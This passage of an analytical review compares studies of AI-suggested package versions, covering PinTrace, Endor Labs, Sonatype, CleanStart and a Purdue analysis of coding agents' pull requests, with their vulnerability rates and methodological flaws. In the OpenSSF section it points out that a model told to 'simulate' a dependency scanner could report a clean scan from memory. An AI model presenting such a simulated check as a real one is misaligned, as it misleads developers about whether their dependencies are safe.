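Wang and colleagues infer that this happened from the fact that every model's library vulnerability rate is above 8.67%. But they give 8.67% as a share of libraries, whereas the vulnerability rate is a share of uses. If the libraries without a safe release include a popular one, they make up more than 8.67% of uses, and a model could exceed that figure without adding anything.

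Flask is probably such a case. The researchers' release data seems to lack version 3.1.3, the first without the February 2026 flaw, so their list would have contained no safe version of Flask. Flask appears in 61 tasks, and GPT-5.4 had 109 exposed tasks when given the version list, so Flask could account for more than half of them. A list that included 3.1.3 might have cut GPT-5.4's exposure to as little as 5%.

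Flask can't explain why the library vulnerability rates for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 30B stayed above 20%. These models probably added more libraries or ignored more of the recommendations. The rates don't show which, because a vulnerable version counts the same either way.

The experiment also makes the version list look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers used the same advisory data to choose the recommended versions and to score the answers, so a model that followed a CVE-free recommendation could not be marked wrong. A developer's list goes out of date, and one that recommended cryptography 46.0.5 would have done so when the June advisory appeared. Anyone who supplies versions in a prompt therefore has to update the list as new advisories appear.

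### Most libraries have a safe release, but rarely in the same series

In the study, 91.33% of libraries had a CVE-free release. But for 95.11% of the vulnerable versions that the models used, every release in the same major series had at least one CVE.

The 95.11% is a share of the 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions and is based only on releases with the same major version, whereas the 91.33% is a share of libraries and is based on every release.

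Suppose a library has 20 vulnerable releases spread over series 1 to 4, and its only safe release is 5.0. If models use all 20, the library adds 20 to the count of versions with no safe release in their series, and one to the count of libraries with a safe release in any series. A few libraries like this can make both figures very high.

In late February 2026, for example, a program that pinned the cryptography package to 41.0.3 had no safe version in the same series, but 46.0.5, five major versions later, was safe.

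The releases missing from the researchers' data make the 95.11% too high and the 91.33% too low. With complete release data, the two findings would be closer, but they would still differ for libraries that fix flaws only in their newest series.

This matters because maintainers often remove or change functions in a new major version. Supplying the version list tests only the easier case, where the model gets the version first and can write code for it. A developer who finds the vulnerability afterwards has to change the version under existing code, which is riskier.

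### How often the code was both safe and compatible

A safe version helps only if the program can run with it, so Wang and colleagues installed each program's packages together in a fresh Python 3.12 environment. If that succeeded, they ran a type checker, which reads the code and reports problems such as calls to functions that the installed version doesn't have. They counted a program as compatible if neither step produced an error.

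With the ordinary inline prompt, the share of tasks that were both safe and compatible ranged from 12.1% for MiniMax M2.5 to 36.9% for GPT-5.4. Between 19.9% and 44.5% of tasks were neither. With the requirements-file prompt, the share that were both rose to between 31.2% and 49.6%, largely because models omitted most versions and the researchers filled in the latest releases.

These figures probably understate how much of the code works. On BigCodeBench, where each task comes with tests, the check flagged 22.65% of GPT-5.4's programs as incompatible, but more than a third of those passed their tests. Also, Stack Overflow answers are often fragments that refer to variables defined elsewhere, and a type checker reports those missing variables as errors whatever versions the model chose.

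Installation errors are more clear-cut, and they were the largest single cause of incompatibility for every model. With the inline prompt, they affected between 124 tasks (GPT-5.4) and 472 (Qwen3 235B). The most common reason was a conflict, where two packages at their stated versions need different versions of another package. The number of conflicts ranged from 84 to 249 across the models.

### Old versions on newer releases of Python

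Another 8 to 134 installation failures per model happened because Python no longer includes distutils, a module that many older packages need to install. Python's *distutils* page lists 3.11 as the last version to include it. The separate package setuptools still provides a copy, but according to Python's release notes for 3.12, new virtual environments no longer contain setuptools by default. An old package that needs distutils therefore fails to install in a fresh environment unless setuptools is installed first.

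This is much more likely because the models tend to specify old releases. The NumPy version they specified most often, 1.24.3, came out in April 2023, six months before Python 3.12.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four versions of Python, using BigCodeBench tasks. The table gives the share of compatible programs for some of the models.

| Model and prompt | Python 3.8 | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.14 |
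|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, inline | 9.47% | 74.78% | 78.72% | 27.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, inline | 75.28% | 87.95% | 21.89% | 17.34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, inline | 57.56% | 90.77% | 34.19% | 13.90% |
| MiniMax M2.5, inline | 79.83% | 91.88% | 21.28% | 15.74% |
| GPT-5.4, requirements file | 2.95% | 14.76% | 91.64% | 91.14% |

Most models' stated versions worked best on Python 3.10. GPT-5.4 chose newer releases, so its stated versions worked best on 3.12 and less well on 3.14. Its requirements files, which mostly left the version open, worked on both 3.12 and 3.14. They almost never worked on 3.8, because recent packages have dropped support for that version.

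The ranking of models by compatibility changes with the Python version, although Wang and colleagues say it stays the same. With the inline prompt, GPT-5.4 is first of ten on Python 3.12, seventh on 3.10 and last on 3.8. MiniMax is last on 3.12 and third on 3.10. The compatibility scores therefore depend heavily on the Python version, and a low score on 3.12 doesn't mean that the package versions a model picks never work together.

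A developer could install the old versions by using an old Python, but that creates another security problem. Python's list of supported versions shows that 3.8 has reached its end of life, and the release schedule for 3.10 planned security fixes only until about October 2026.

### Changing the version while keeping the code

Wang and colleagues next checked whether the stated versions had caused the failed installations. They selected tasks that had failed to install and whose stated versions had no known CVEs. They left the generated code unchanged and replaced each failing version with one up to three releases earlier or later, trying at most 40 combinations per task.

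This fixed the installation in 746 of 1,657 qualifying tasks (45%) across all ten models, ranging from 17% for GPT-5.4 (11 of 64) to 55% for Qwen3 30B (77 of 140). In 526 of those fixed tasks, the unchanged code also passed the type checker, so the model had written code that suited a nearby release but had named one that wouldn't install.

The other 55% may have the same problem. A package that needed distutils may have needed it for years, so a working release could be far more than three steps away. The search could also miss a working combination when several packages conflict.

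Only five of the 746 successful replacements introduced a new CVE. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a small version change can fix a program that uses a vulnerable version, because the test began with versions that had no known CVEs, and releases published close together tend to share the same flaws.

The version list improved compatibility much more, because it could include releases far from the ones the models usually chose. On BigCodeBench, the share of compatible programs rose to between 79% and 92%. Claude and MiniMax had been writing reasonable code for package versions that wouldn't install. With the list, Claude's programs passed all their tests in 45.87% of tasks, up from 7.32%, and MiniMax's in 45.08%, up from 6.49%.

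GPT-5.4's pass rate on the tests went from 48.62% to 46.67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of its failures under the ordinary prompt were programs that ran but gave wrong results. So for GPT-5.4, supplying safe versions cut exposure by three quarters with little or no loss of working code.

Adding the API descriptions to the version list lowered the pass rate for six of the ten models. Claude's fell furthest, to 41.90%. The researchers chose the descriptions by matching them to the question's wording, which describes a goal and may not mention the functions the program needs.

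### What the OpenSSF recommends

Developers can put standing instructions for a coding assistant in a file that it reads before each task. In August 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published sample text for such files. OpenSSF (2025) says its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and invites people to experiment with them. Balter and Wheeler (2025) announced the guide in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, writing that more secure prompts make secure results more likely, though assistants will still make mistakes.

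That may well be true of flaws in the code itself. In Andročec's study, a security instruction cut reported findings in whole web applications by about a third, although the coding tool still chose the dependencies. PinTrace gives much less reason for optimism about package versions.

The OpenSSF's sample text includes an instruction to "prefer the latest stable release" when suggesting a version. This is a better instruction than the warning in PinTrace because it doesn't require knowledge of CVEs. But the model still has to identify the latest release, and the models in PinTrace typically gave versions well behind their cutoffs. PinTrace didn't test this wording. *YUL* (2026) argues that prompting alone can't make coding agents follow this rule, and proposes a program outside the model that blocks stale versions.

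The sample text also asks for exact versions or version ranges. A range with no upper limit is less risky than an exact version because it allows later releases that contain fixes. In PinTrace, most models had higher exposure when they stated more versions.

A third instruction in the sample asks the assistant to "run or simulate" security tools, including a dependency scanner, and to revise the code until it passes. A real scanner looks up each version in a current database, but a model simulating one has to rely on its memory of advisories. If that memory is as poor as the PinTrace results suggest, a clean simulated scan is very little evidence that the versions are safe, and it could do harm if a developer mistakes it for a real check.

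OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, relies less on the model. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises developers to run an auditing tool on every AI-generated dependency list before merging it, and to fail the build when the tool finds a known vulnerability. It also advises them to check suggested versions against a database such as OSV, and to handle later updates through their normal process instead of asking an AI for a newer version. This advice fits the PinTrace evidence better, because the version list worked by giving models lookup results they could not produce from memory.

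## Security companies' tests of suggested versions and upgrades

Some of the most quoted figures on vulnerabilities in AI-suggested packages come from companies that sell protection against them. Endor Labs sells dependency scanning, Sonatype sells a service that recommends package versions to coding agents, and CleanStart sells pre-checked software images. All three benefit from alarming numbers, so it matters how much of their work an outsider can check.

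### Endor Labs' 49%

Plate and Compagna (2025), in *State of Dependency Management 2025*, report that 49% of the dependency versions imported by coding agents had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist. Only one in five was safe, which Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* defines as existing and having no known vulnerability. The test covered PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET.

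The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The researchers ran it with three models, with and without outside tools, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has also written with Endor Labs. Endor Labs' public summary leaves out the models' names, the tasks, the number of versions tested and the reference date, so nobody could repeat the test from the summary alone.

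The headline figures are the worst results, not averages. Depending on the model, 44% to 49% of versions were vulnerable and 15.5% to 33.7% did not exist.

The summary doesn't specify what the 49% is a share of, but Endor Labs probably included nonexistent versions in the total, whereas Wang and colleagues removed them. If 34 of 100 suggested versions don't exist and 49% of the other 66 are vulnerable, about 34 are safe, or one in three. If instead 49 of all 100 are vulnerable, 17 are safe, which is much closer to the reported one in five.

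Without the nonexistent versions, the rate would be 49 out of 66, or 74%. Using the low end of both ranges instead gives 52%. Both rates are higher than the 33% to 46% that PinTrace found when models stated versions in comments. The two studies differ in their tasks, registries and dates, and Endor Labs has published too little to show which of these differences matter.

Endor Labs has also changed how it describes the 49%. Its *When AI Imports Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) still gives the figure as a share of versions. Two months later, the company's *Hallucinated Packages* (2026) gave it as a share of dependencies and cited a different Endor Labs report, about malware, as the source. That post also lists the 34% next to the 19.7% from Spracklen and colleagues, who counted only invented package names. The 34% is a share of versions, so it presumably also includes missing versions of real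 packages.

### Upgrading is a different task from choosing

Sonatype gave models a package that a company already used and asked which version to move to. This task differs from the PinTrace task in several ways. The project already has code that calls the package, so a new version can break that code. Keeping the current version is a possible answer, and often a good one. If the model names a version that doesn't exist, the installer rejects it and the project keeps its current version, along with any flaws in it.

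An upgrade can remove many advisories and still end at a vulnerable version, as with cryptography 48.0.1. A study of upgrades therefore has to compare the versions before and after the upgrade, and its results aren't comparable to a library vulnerability rate.

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the direct dependencies of business applications scanned between June and August 2025. Researchers gave the model each package's name, registry and current version, and collected 36,870 recommendations. Of these, 10,235 (27.76%) named a version that does not exist.

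Sonatype published the prompt, which helps to explain the result. It told GPT-5 that if newer releases might exist beyond its knowledge, it should "still provide a specific version". GPT-5 had no way to look anything up, and it also had to state its confidence:

| GPT-5's confidence | Recommendations | Nonexistent versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.69% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.20% |
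| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.38% |

A tool that discarded the low-confidence answers would cut the rate to 18.2%, but it would also lose a third of the recommendations. Sonatype acknowledges that a real product might decline to answer when unsure. It also describes GPT-5 as 98% accurate when confident, but "accurate" here means only that the recommended version existed, and that version could still have been vulnerable.

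GPT-5 even recommended two malicious npm releases, color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, which attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attack came after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model had presumably guessed the next version numbers, which the attackers had used for their releases.

### Taking the latest release did better than GPT-5

Sonatype compared GPT-5's upgrade advice with simple rules across 856 applications. It scored each version from 0 to 100, based on the version's worst flaw and how many kinds of flaw it had, and estimated the work each upgrade would take.

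| How the version was chosen | Average gain in security score | Estimated hours per application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120.4% | 192 |
| Latest release | 267.1% | 314 |
| Sonatype, avoiding breaking changes | 258.4% | 58 |
| Sonatype, highest score | 306.7% | 196 |

Choosing the latest release, which anyone can look up for free, produced more than twice GPT-5's gain. GPT-5 also made 345 components less secure, a little under 1% of the total. However, Sonatype scored GPT-5 on security without mentioning security in the prompt.

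The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting score. A 30-point rise is a gain of 300% from a score of 10 but 50% from a score of 60. The percentages also don't show how many flaws each rule removed.

Sonatype's main argument against always taking the latest release is the cost, which the company estimates at $29,516 per application. The researchers calculated this figure without timing any developers. They sorted upgrades into four groups by the number of breaking changes, assigned hours to each group, and applied a rate of $94 an hour. Where they had no data on breaking changes, they guessed from how far the version number moved. The ranking of upgrade rules by cost is plausible, since large version jumps do break more code, but the dollar amounts depend on the assumed hours, the hourly rate, and those guesses.

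Anyone could repeat the test for nonexistent versions on their own packages, because the prompt and the registries are public. The security scores are harder to check because they come from Sonatype's private vulnerability data. Sonatype's severity category for a flaw matches the public NVD's only 55.7% of the time.

### Newer models more often advise no change

Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026 on the same task. The older models, including GPT-5, named a nonexistent version about a quarter of the time. The best of the newer models did so about 6% of the time.

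Over the same period, advice to keep the current version roughly doubled. A current version always exists, so this advice lowers the rate of invented versions automatically. Sonatype argues that the models became more cautious without learning more about which versions exist. The approximate totals support this:

| Recommendation | Older models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| A version that doesn't exist | 25% | 6% |
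| Keep the current version | 17% | 33% |
| A different version that does exist (the remainder) | 58% | 61% |

The newest models recommended real upgrades only slightly more often than the older ones. They invented fewer versions and more often advised keeping the current one. The second change was nearly as large as the first, but the totals don't establish that both involved the same packages.

Sonatype considers this caution a hidden drawback because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 Critical and High vulnerabilities in place. But 93% to 95% of the advice to keep the current version concerned versions with no known vulnerability. In those cases, following the advice avoided the risk of breaking anything. Declining to guess also saves developers the time they would waste discovering that a suggested version doesn't exist.

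The remaining 5% to 7% can be serious. Four models recommended staying on versions 15.3 to 15.5 of Next.js, a framework for building websites, which have a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server without logging in. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, so its training data could not have included the flaw's public disclosure that December. Like PinTrace, Sonatype judged every model by vulnerability data from February 2026, which puts older models at a disadvantage.

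### What models did with live data

Endor Labs and Sonatype both report that lookup tools make a large difference. In Endor Labs' test, the share of safe versions rose from about 20% to 57% when the agent had security tools, which the company calls a threefold improvement. The agent still chose unsafe versions 43% of the time, down from about 80%.

Resilient Cyber adds that asking Cursor for non-vulnerable versions reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. In PinTrace, a similar warning made no difference on average. The results may differ because Cursor could look up versions and the PinTrace models could not, but Endor Labs' published figures are not enough to confirm this.

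Sonatype's best-known claim is that its approach produced "zero AI hallucinations" across the same 36,870 components. The methods appendix describes rules that pick a version from Sonatype's own records of real releases, so they can't suggest one that doesn't exist. It describes no run in which a model received live data, so the result doesn't show how a model behaves with a lookup tool.

The follow-up does include a small test of this kind, using 397 difficult packages. The researchers gave GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, access to Sonatype's recommendation service. For each package, the model chose whether to request a ranked list of versions with their vulnerabilities and breaking changes.

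| Model | Nonexistent versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano alone | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano with Sonatype's service | 6.8% |

The tool clearly helped, but the 88.9% exaggerates the improvement. The researchers chose about 220 of the packages because GPT-5 Nano had already invented versions for them. The comparison with the two larger models is fairer, although the researchers included some packages because several large models had failed on them. Even with live data, a model still named versions that don't exist for about 27 packages (6.8%).

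GPT-5 Nano with the service also left 19 fewer Critical and 38 fewer High vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Sonatype concludes that access to data matters more than model size. To support that conclusion, the researchers would need to test the larger models with the service too. They would also need a run with a plain registry lookup to show how much of the benefit comes from Sonatype's data and how much from any list of real versions.

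The evidence is weaker for a broader claim, that live data removes 60% to 70% of the remaining Critical and High vulnerabilities. The claim seems to rest on comparing the models' choices with Sonatype's own, and Sonatype uses its own data both to pick the versions and to evaluate them. Its totals are also inconsistent. In one place, Sonatype reports that the models' full advice leaves roughly 4,100 to 5,300 Critical and High vulnerabilities. In another, it gives a range of 10,830 to 14,325 for what appears to be the same quantity and reports that live data removes 6,400 to 9,900 of them, which is more than the first total. Sonatype doesn't explain the difference.

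### CleanStart's 20% is almost certainly Endor Labs' figure

CleanStart published its *State of Software Dependency Trust 2026* in November 2026. It found that only 20% of tested AI suggestions were both valid and free of known vulnerabilities, according to *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026). This seems to confirm Endor Labs' result from a year earlier.

CleanStart's 20% figure is much more likely to be Endor Labs' one-in-five result than a separate finding. Both use the same definition of a safe version, and according to Mitchell, CleanStart compiled its study from published audits, surveys, registry data and other existing sources. Two other figures match Sonatype's: live data reduced high-risk recommendations by roughly 70%, and a fix was already available for about 95% of vulnerable downloads. The figures on 947 audited codebases may come from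 Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), an annual review of commercial code.

Anyone who cites both companies for the 20% figure is therefore probably counting one experiment twice. The 70% figure has the same problem and is also affected by the unexplained totals in Sonatype's follow-up.

### What developers say about updates

In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 308 people who work on software security. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) presents the findings in a post by the chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

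In the survey, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of external dependencies in their code, and 16% said the tools had reduced it. Nobody counted the packages in the respondents' projects before and after they adopted the tools, and a team whose project grew for other reasons may attribute the increase to AI. If the 60% are right, exposure to known vulnerabilities would rise even with no change in how well models choose versions.

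Of those surveyed, 83% were concerned about the maintenance that a high volume of component updates brings, 44% felt prepared for it, and 43% were already dealing with it. These answers can't confirm Endor Labs' or Sonatype's rates, because respondents weren't asked to check which versions their tools had suggested.

They do support Sonatype's decision to count breaking changes, since an upgrade removes flaws only once a team installs it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of a lack of time (22%).

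## Dependency changes in pull requests by agents and by people

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) examines dependency changes that coding agents and people proposed to real projects, whereas PinTrace and the security companies' tests gave models artificial tasks. The Purdue University team has also presented the figures under the title *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*.

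The changes came as pull requests, which others can comment on before a maintainer merges them into the project or rejects them. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives an example in which GitHub Copilot receives a reported issue, writes a fix and opens a pull request. A human reviewer comments, and Copilot responds with another commit (a saved set of edits).

The Purdue study uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Singla and colleagues took the 33,596 agent requests in repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars and compared them with 6,618 requests labelled as human. They extracted 117,062 dependency changes from the manifests, 53,277 by agents and 63,785 by people. The changes span seven package ecosystems, but 71.8% are in npm.

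### How AIDev tells agents from people

In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) identified agents' pull requests by the marks each agent leaves. Devin has its own GitHub account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name, and Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author. An agent's pull request without any of these marks would be missing from the agent group and could end up in the human one.

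For the human group, they sampled requests from popular repositories and excluded only those by coding agents, so the group could still include ordinary bots' requests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked the 6,618 "human" requests and removed 1,044 (16%) that bots or AI agents had written. Singla and colleagues used all 6,618.

Dependabot and Renovate are bots that propose dependency updates, often to remove a known vulnerability. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) found that they mention vulnerability identifiers more than any other bots in these repositories. If the human group includes some of their pull requests, fixes that a bot proposed are counted as people's, which could greatly affect the results for security fixes.

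The requests are also old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' requests run from December 2024 to July 2025 and the human ones from January to June 2025. Codex, which OpenAI released in May 2025, made 21,799 of the agents' requests, or nearly two thirds.

### Only advisories published before the request

For each dependency that a request added or updated, Singla and colleagues searched ecosyste.ms, a service that combines advisories from GitHub, OSV and other databases. They counted only advisories published before the request, since its author could not have known about later ones.

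For example, if an agent pinned requests 2.31.0 and Flask 2.3.3 in June 2025, only the requests version counts as vulnerable, because the Flask flaw was not yet public. PinTrace counts both because it uses a later reference date.

The researchers read only manifests, so they missed transitive dependencies. When a manifest gives a version range, the version in the file may be older than the one installed.

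### Agents chose vulnerable versions more often

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable versions with a patch available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable versions needing a major upgrade | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
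| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

The dependency versions that agents chose were vulnerable about one and a half times as often as those that people chose. For both groups, a patched version already existed in most of these cases, so looking up the advisory would have been enough to avoid the flaw.

The larger difference is how far the project would have to upgrade to reach a safe version. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes a typical major upgrade, in which Dependabot proposed moving a project from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 of glob, an npm package for finding files. The bot edited only the manifest files, but a person then had to change the program and its tests because the new version exposes its functions differently.

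These major upgrades account for most of the gap between agents and people. The table below converts the published figures into vulnerable versions per 1,000 dependencies added or updated, assuming that every version needing a major upgrade has a patch available.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller upgrade is enough | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| A major upgrade is needed | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| No patched version | 3.3 | 2.7 |
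| Total | 24.6 | 16.4 |

Agents and people were almost equally likely to pick a vulnerable version that a small upgrade would fix, but agents were four times as likely as people to pick one from a series that had no fix. Many npm manifests use ranges such as `^1.2.3`, which allow later releases up to the next major version. A fresh installation may therefore repair the cases in the first row without anyone noticing them, but it can't repair those in the second row.

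The most likely reason is that agents chose older versions, as the models in PinTrace did. But an agent may also have had to match a project that already used an old release series. A repository often has several manifests, and an agent adding a package to one has good reason to copy the version from another.

Agents' vulnerable versions had more vulnerabilities each than people's, but a smaller share were critical. Singla and colleagues list 2,418 vulnerabilities in the agents' 924 versions, or 2.6 each, and 1,309 in people's 659 versions, or 2.0 each. Of the agents' vulnerabilities, 12.0% were critical, compared with 23.3% of people's. Per 1,000 dependencies added or updated, that comes to almost the same number of critical vulnerabilities, 7.7 for agents and 7.6 for people, but more high-severity ones for agents, 16.7 compared with 7.1.

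The researchers suggest checks aimed at the flaws most common in the package versions agents choose, such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The four categories they name cover at most 37% of the agents' vulnerable versions. An advisory lookup works the same way for every category, so there seems to be little reason to limit it to these four.

### People have the higher rate per pull request

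The ranking reverses when the same vulnerable versions are counted per pull request. Agents had 924 in 33,596 pull requests, or about 28 per 1,000, while people had 659 in 6,618, or about 100 per 1,000.

The reversal happens because people added or updated 6.1 dependencies per pull request on average, while agents added or updated 1.1. People therefore had 5.4 times as many chances to pick a vulnerable version, which more than outweighed their lower risk per choice.

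The agents' figure is low in large part because of Codex, which wrote 65% of their requests but made only 23.6% of their dependency changes. Codex made about 0.6 changes per request, compared with 3.5 for the other four agents and 9.6 for people. If all five agents were equally likely to choose a vulnerable version with each change, Codex would choose about 10 vulnerable versions per 1,000 requests and the others about 60. The combined figure of 28 therefore depends heavily on the share of requests that came from Codex.

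The rate per dependency better shows whether agents or people choose versions more safely. The rate per request is more useful to a maintainer estimating how many vulnerable versions a hundred incoming requests will bring. That rate is an average, so if a few large requests contain most of the vulnerable versions, the share of requests with at least one could be much lower.

### Vulnerable dependencies that the requests removed

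A pull request can also fix vulnerabilities by updating or removing the affected dependency. Agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities this way and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. People fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316.

The agents' total looks worse if we count vulnerabilities instead of versions. The versions they introduced had 2,418 vulnerabilities and the ones they fixed had 1,439, a net increase of 979, compared with 98 when counting versions. People's total hardly changes, with a net reduction of 1,245. The vulnerability counts may include duplicates because ecosyste.ms combines several databases.

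Bots may have made some of the fixes counted as human. If each of the 1,044 requests that Duma and colleagues removed had fixed one vulnerable dependency, those requests would account for more than half of people's 1,975 fixes. Even without those fixes, people would have fixed more vulnerable dependencies than they introduced.

Deleting code also counts as a fix. A maintainer who deletes an abandoned example project removes every vulnerable version in its manifest without making any decision about versions. Removals make up about 37% of people's dependency changes and 29.5% of agents'.

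All these figures describe proposed changes. A maintainer may have rejected a pull request or asked for a newer version before merging it, so the 98 is not the number of vulnerable dependencies that agents added to these projects.

### What else could explain the difference

Singla and colleagues call the human figures a contextual baseline, because they did not match the two groups by task or repository.

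Agents and people probably had different tasks. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 new features and 8,106 bug fixes among the agents' pull requests, but only 1,523 routine maintenance or build changes. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classed about 4% of agents' pull requests as related to security. An agent that nobody asked to update old packages will fix few of them. If people were more often clearing a backlog of security alerts, their better net result may be due more to the assignment than to their judgement.

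The repositories also differ. Li and colleagues originally drew the human pull requests from 818 repositories with at least 500 stars, while the agtents' pull requests come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. After cleaning the data, Duma and colleagues found that only 9,616 of the agents' pull requests were in repositories that also had human ones.

Nearly all of the difference between agents' and human requests in their review figures came from the repositories. At least one person reviewed 16% of all agents' requests and 31% of human requests, but in the repositories that had both, people reviewed 30% of the agents' requests. Nobody has published the same comparison for vulnerable versions, although the data would allow it.

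Large requests are another problem. The median request is about the same size in both groups (62 and 72 added lines), but a quarter of the human requests add at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents. A request that creates a whole project may choose fifty versions at once, often from the same period, so those choices are not independent.

The researchers ran a significance test on the severity ratings but not on the main difference. If every choice were independent, the gap between 2.46% and 1.64% would be about eight standard errors wide, far too large for chance. Clustering multiplies the variance by roughly

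$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of dependencies in a request and $\rho$ is the correlation between choices in the same request. With 81 dependencies per request and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 17 times as large, and the gap shrinks to about two standard errors, on the edge of significance. Requests that large are surely not the norm, so the difference is probably real. But they contribute a large part of the data, and the published totals don't show how large.

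The net result of −98 is much more fragile. A few big requests, each deleting or creating an old project, could change its sign.

### A second count of the same dataset

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) also used AIDev, and its results suggest that agents rarely add dependencies. It examined 26,760 agent pull requests in JavaScript and TypeScript (combined), Python, Go and C#. Of these, 345 (1.3%) added new dependencies, for a total of 2,128. The Purdue study counted many more additions, about 24,000, which made up 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes.

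Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, but they still had 80% of the requests, so this can't explain an elevenfold difference. Both studies ignored lockfiles or left them out of scope, so transitive packages can't explain it either. Most of the gap is in npm:

| Language | Requests | Requests adding a dependency | New dependencies | With a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 7,480 | 9 (0.1%) | 95 | 100% |
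| Python | 7,190 | 200 (2.8%) | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 (0.2%) | 203 | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 (6.1%) | 593 | 46.9% |

If npm's share of all changes in the Purdue study also applies to the agents' additions, agents in that study added about 17,000 npm packages, compared with the 95 that Twist and Zhang found.

Singla and colleagues reconstructed each manifest before and after the change and compared the two lists of dependencies, while Twist and Zhang searched the added lines for patterns that look like dependencies. The pattern search works well for Python's requirements.txt, where every line is a dependency, and for C#, where each entry is labelled `PackageReference`. But an entry in package.json, such as `"lodash": "~4.17.21"`, looks like many other settings in the file. The heading `"dependencies"` further up identifies it, but an agent that adds one package to an existing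 file leaves that heading unchanged, so it isn't among the added lines. Go has a similar problem when a manifest lists its packages in a block under a single `require`.

A search that requires the heading would therefore find JavaScript and Go dependencies mainly in new manifests. The results fit this explanation. The nine JavaScript requests added 10.6 packages on average and the 16 Go requests added 12.7, compared with 6.2 for Python and 4.9 for C#. New projects would be expected to add more packages. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, but few of those may have changed a manifest.

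For Python and C# together, 3.5% of pull requests added a dependency, which is more believable than 1.3% but still low. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents avoid new packages because they have trouble installing them. This may be true in Python, but the JavaScript count is too doubtful to support it.

The Purdue count may also be too high. AIDev stores changes commit by commit, and agents' pull requests average 2.6 commits each. If the researchers compared manifests at each commit, a package that an agent added, removed and added again would count twice.

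Agents stated a version for 75% of new dependencies, which Twist and Zhang take as evidence of good versioning habits. The file formats explain much of that figure. Entries in package.json and go.mod normally include a version or range, so the 100% for JavaScript and Go reflects the format. Some C# projects keep versions in a separate central file, which could account for the low figure for C#. Only Python lets authors choose whether to include a version on the line that names the package, and there agents stated one 82.5% of the time. A stated version can still be vulnerable, and Twist and Zhang did not look up advisories.

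They found that maintainers merged 57.4% of the requests that added dependencies, compared with 72.5% of all requests. If that lower rate also holds for requests with vulnerable versions, many of the Purdue study's 924 never reached the projects.

### Why the rates are so far below those for snippets

In PinTrace, 33% to 46% of library uses were vulnerable when models had to state versions in comments. That is 13 to 19 times the agents' 2.46%, and both figures are shares of dependencies, so the difference isn't just that one study counted tasks. (With three independent choices at 2.46% each, a task would have a 7% chance of exposure.)

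The choice of packages explains part of the difference. PinTrace includes a task only if it involves a package with at least one past advisory. The pull requests can include any package a project might use, and many of these have never had an advisory. Twist and Zhang found that the dependencies agents add are often testing and development tools, such as pytest and xunit. Some entries may also be internal packages, since large repositories often contain packages that depend on each other. In Rust, these were so hard to tell apart from public packages that Twist and Zhang excluded the language. If the Purdue count includes internal packages, they lower the rate, because public advisories don't cover them.

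The reference date also lowers the rate. With advisories from mid-2025, Flask 2.3.3 would no longer appear in PinTrace's results, and neither would Django 6.0.1, which did not exist yet. But requests 2.31.0 and cryptography 41.0.3 would still count as vulnerable, so the date can't explain the whole difference.

The agents also worked under better conditions. A model answering a PinTrace question must rely on memory, and the prompt requires a version for every import. A coding agent can read the project's manifest and reuse the versions listed there. It can also run the installer, which picks a recent release by default, or look up the available versions in the registry. A person or an automated check may then flag its choice.

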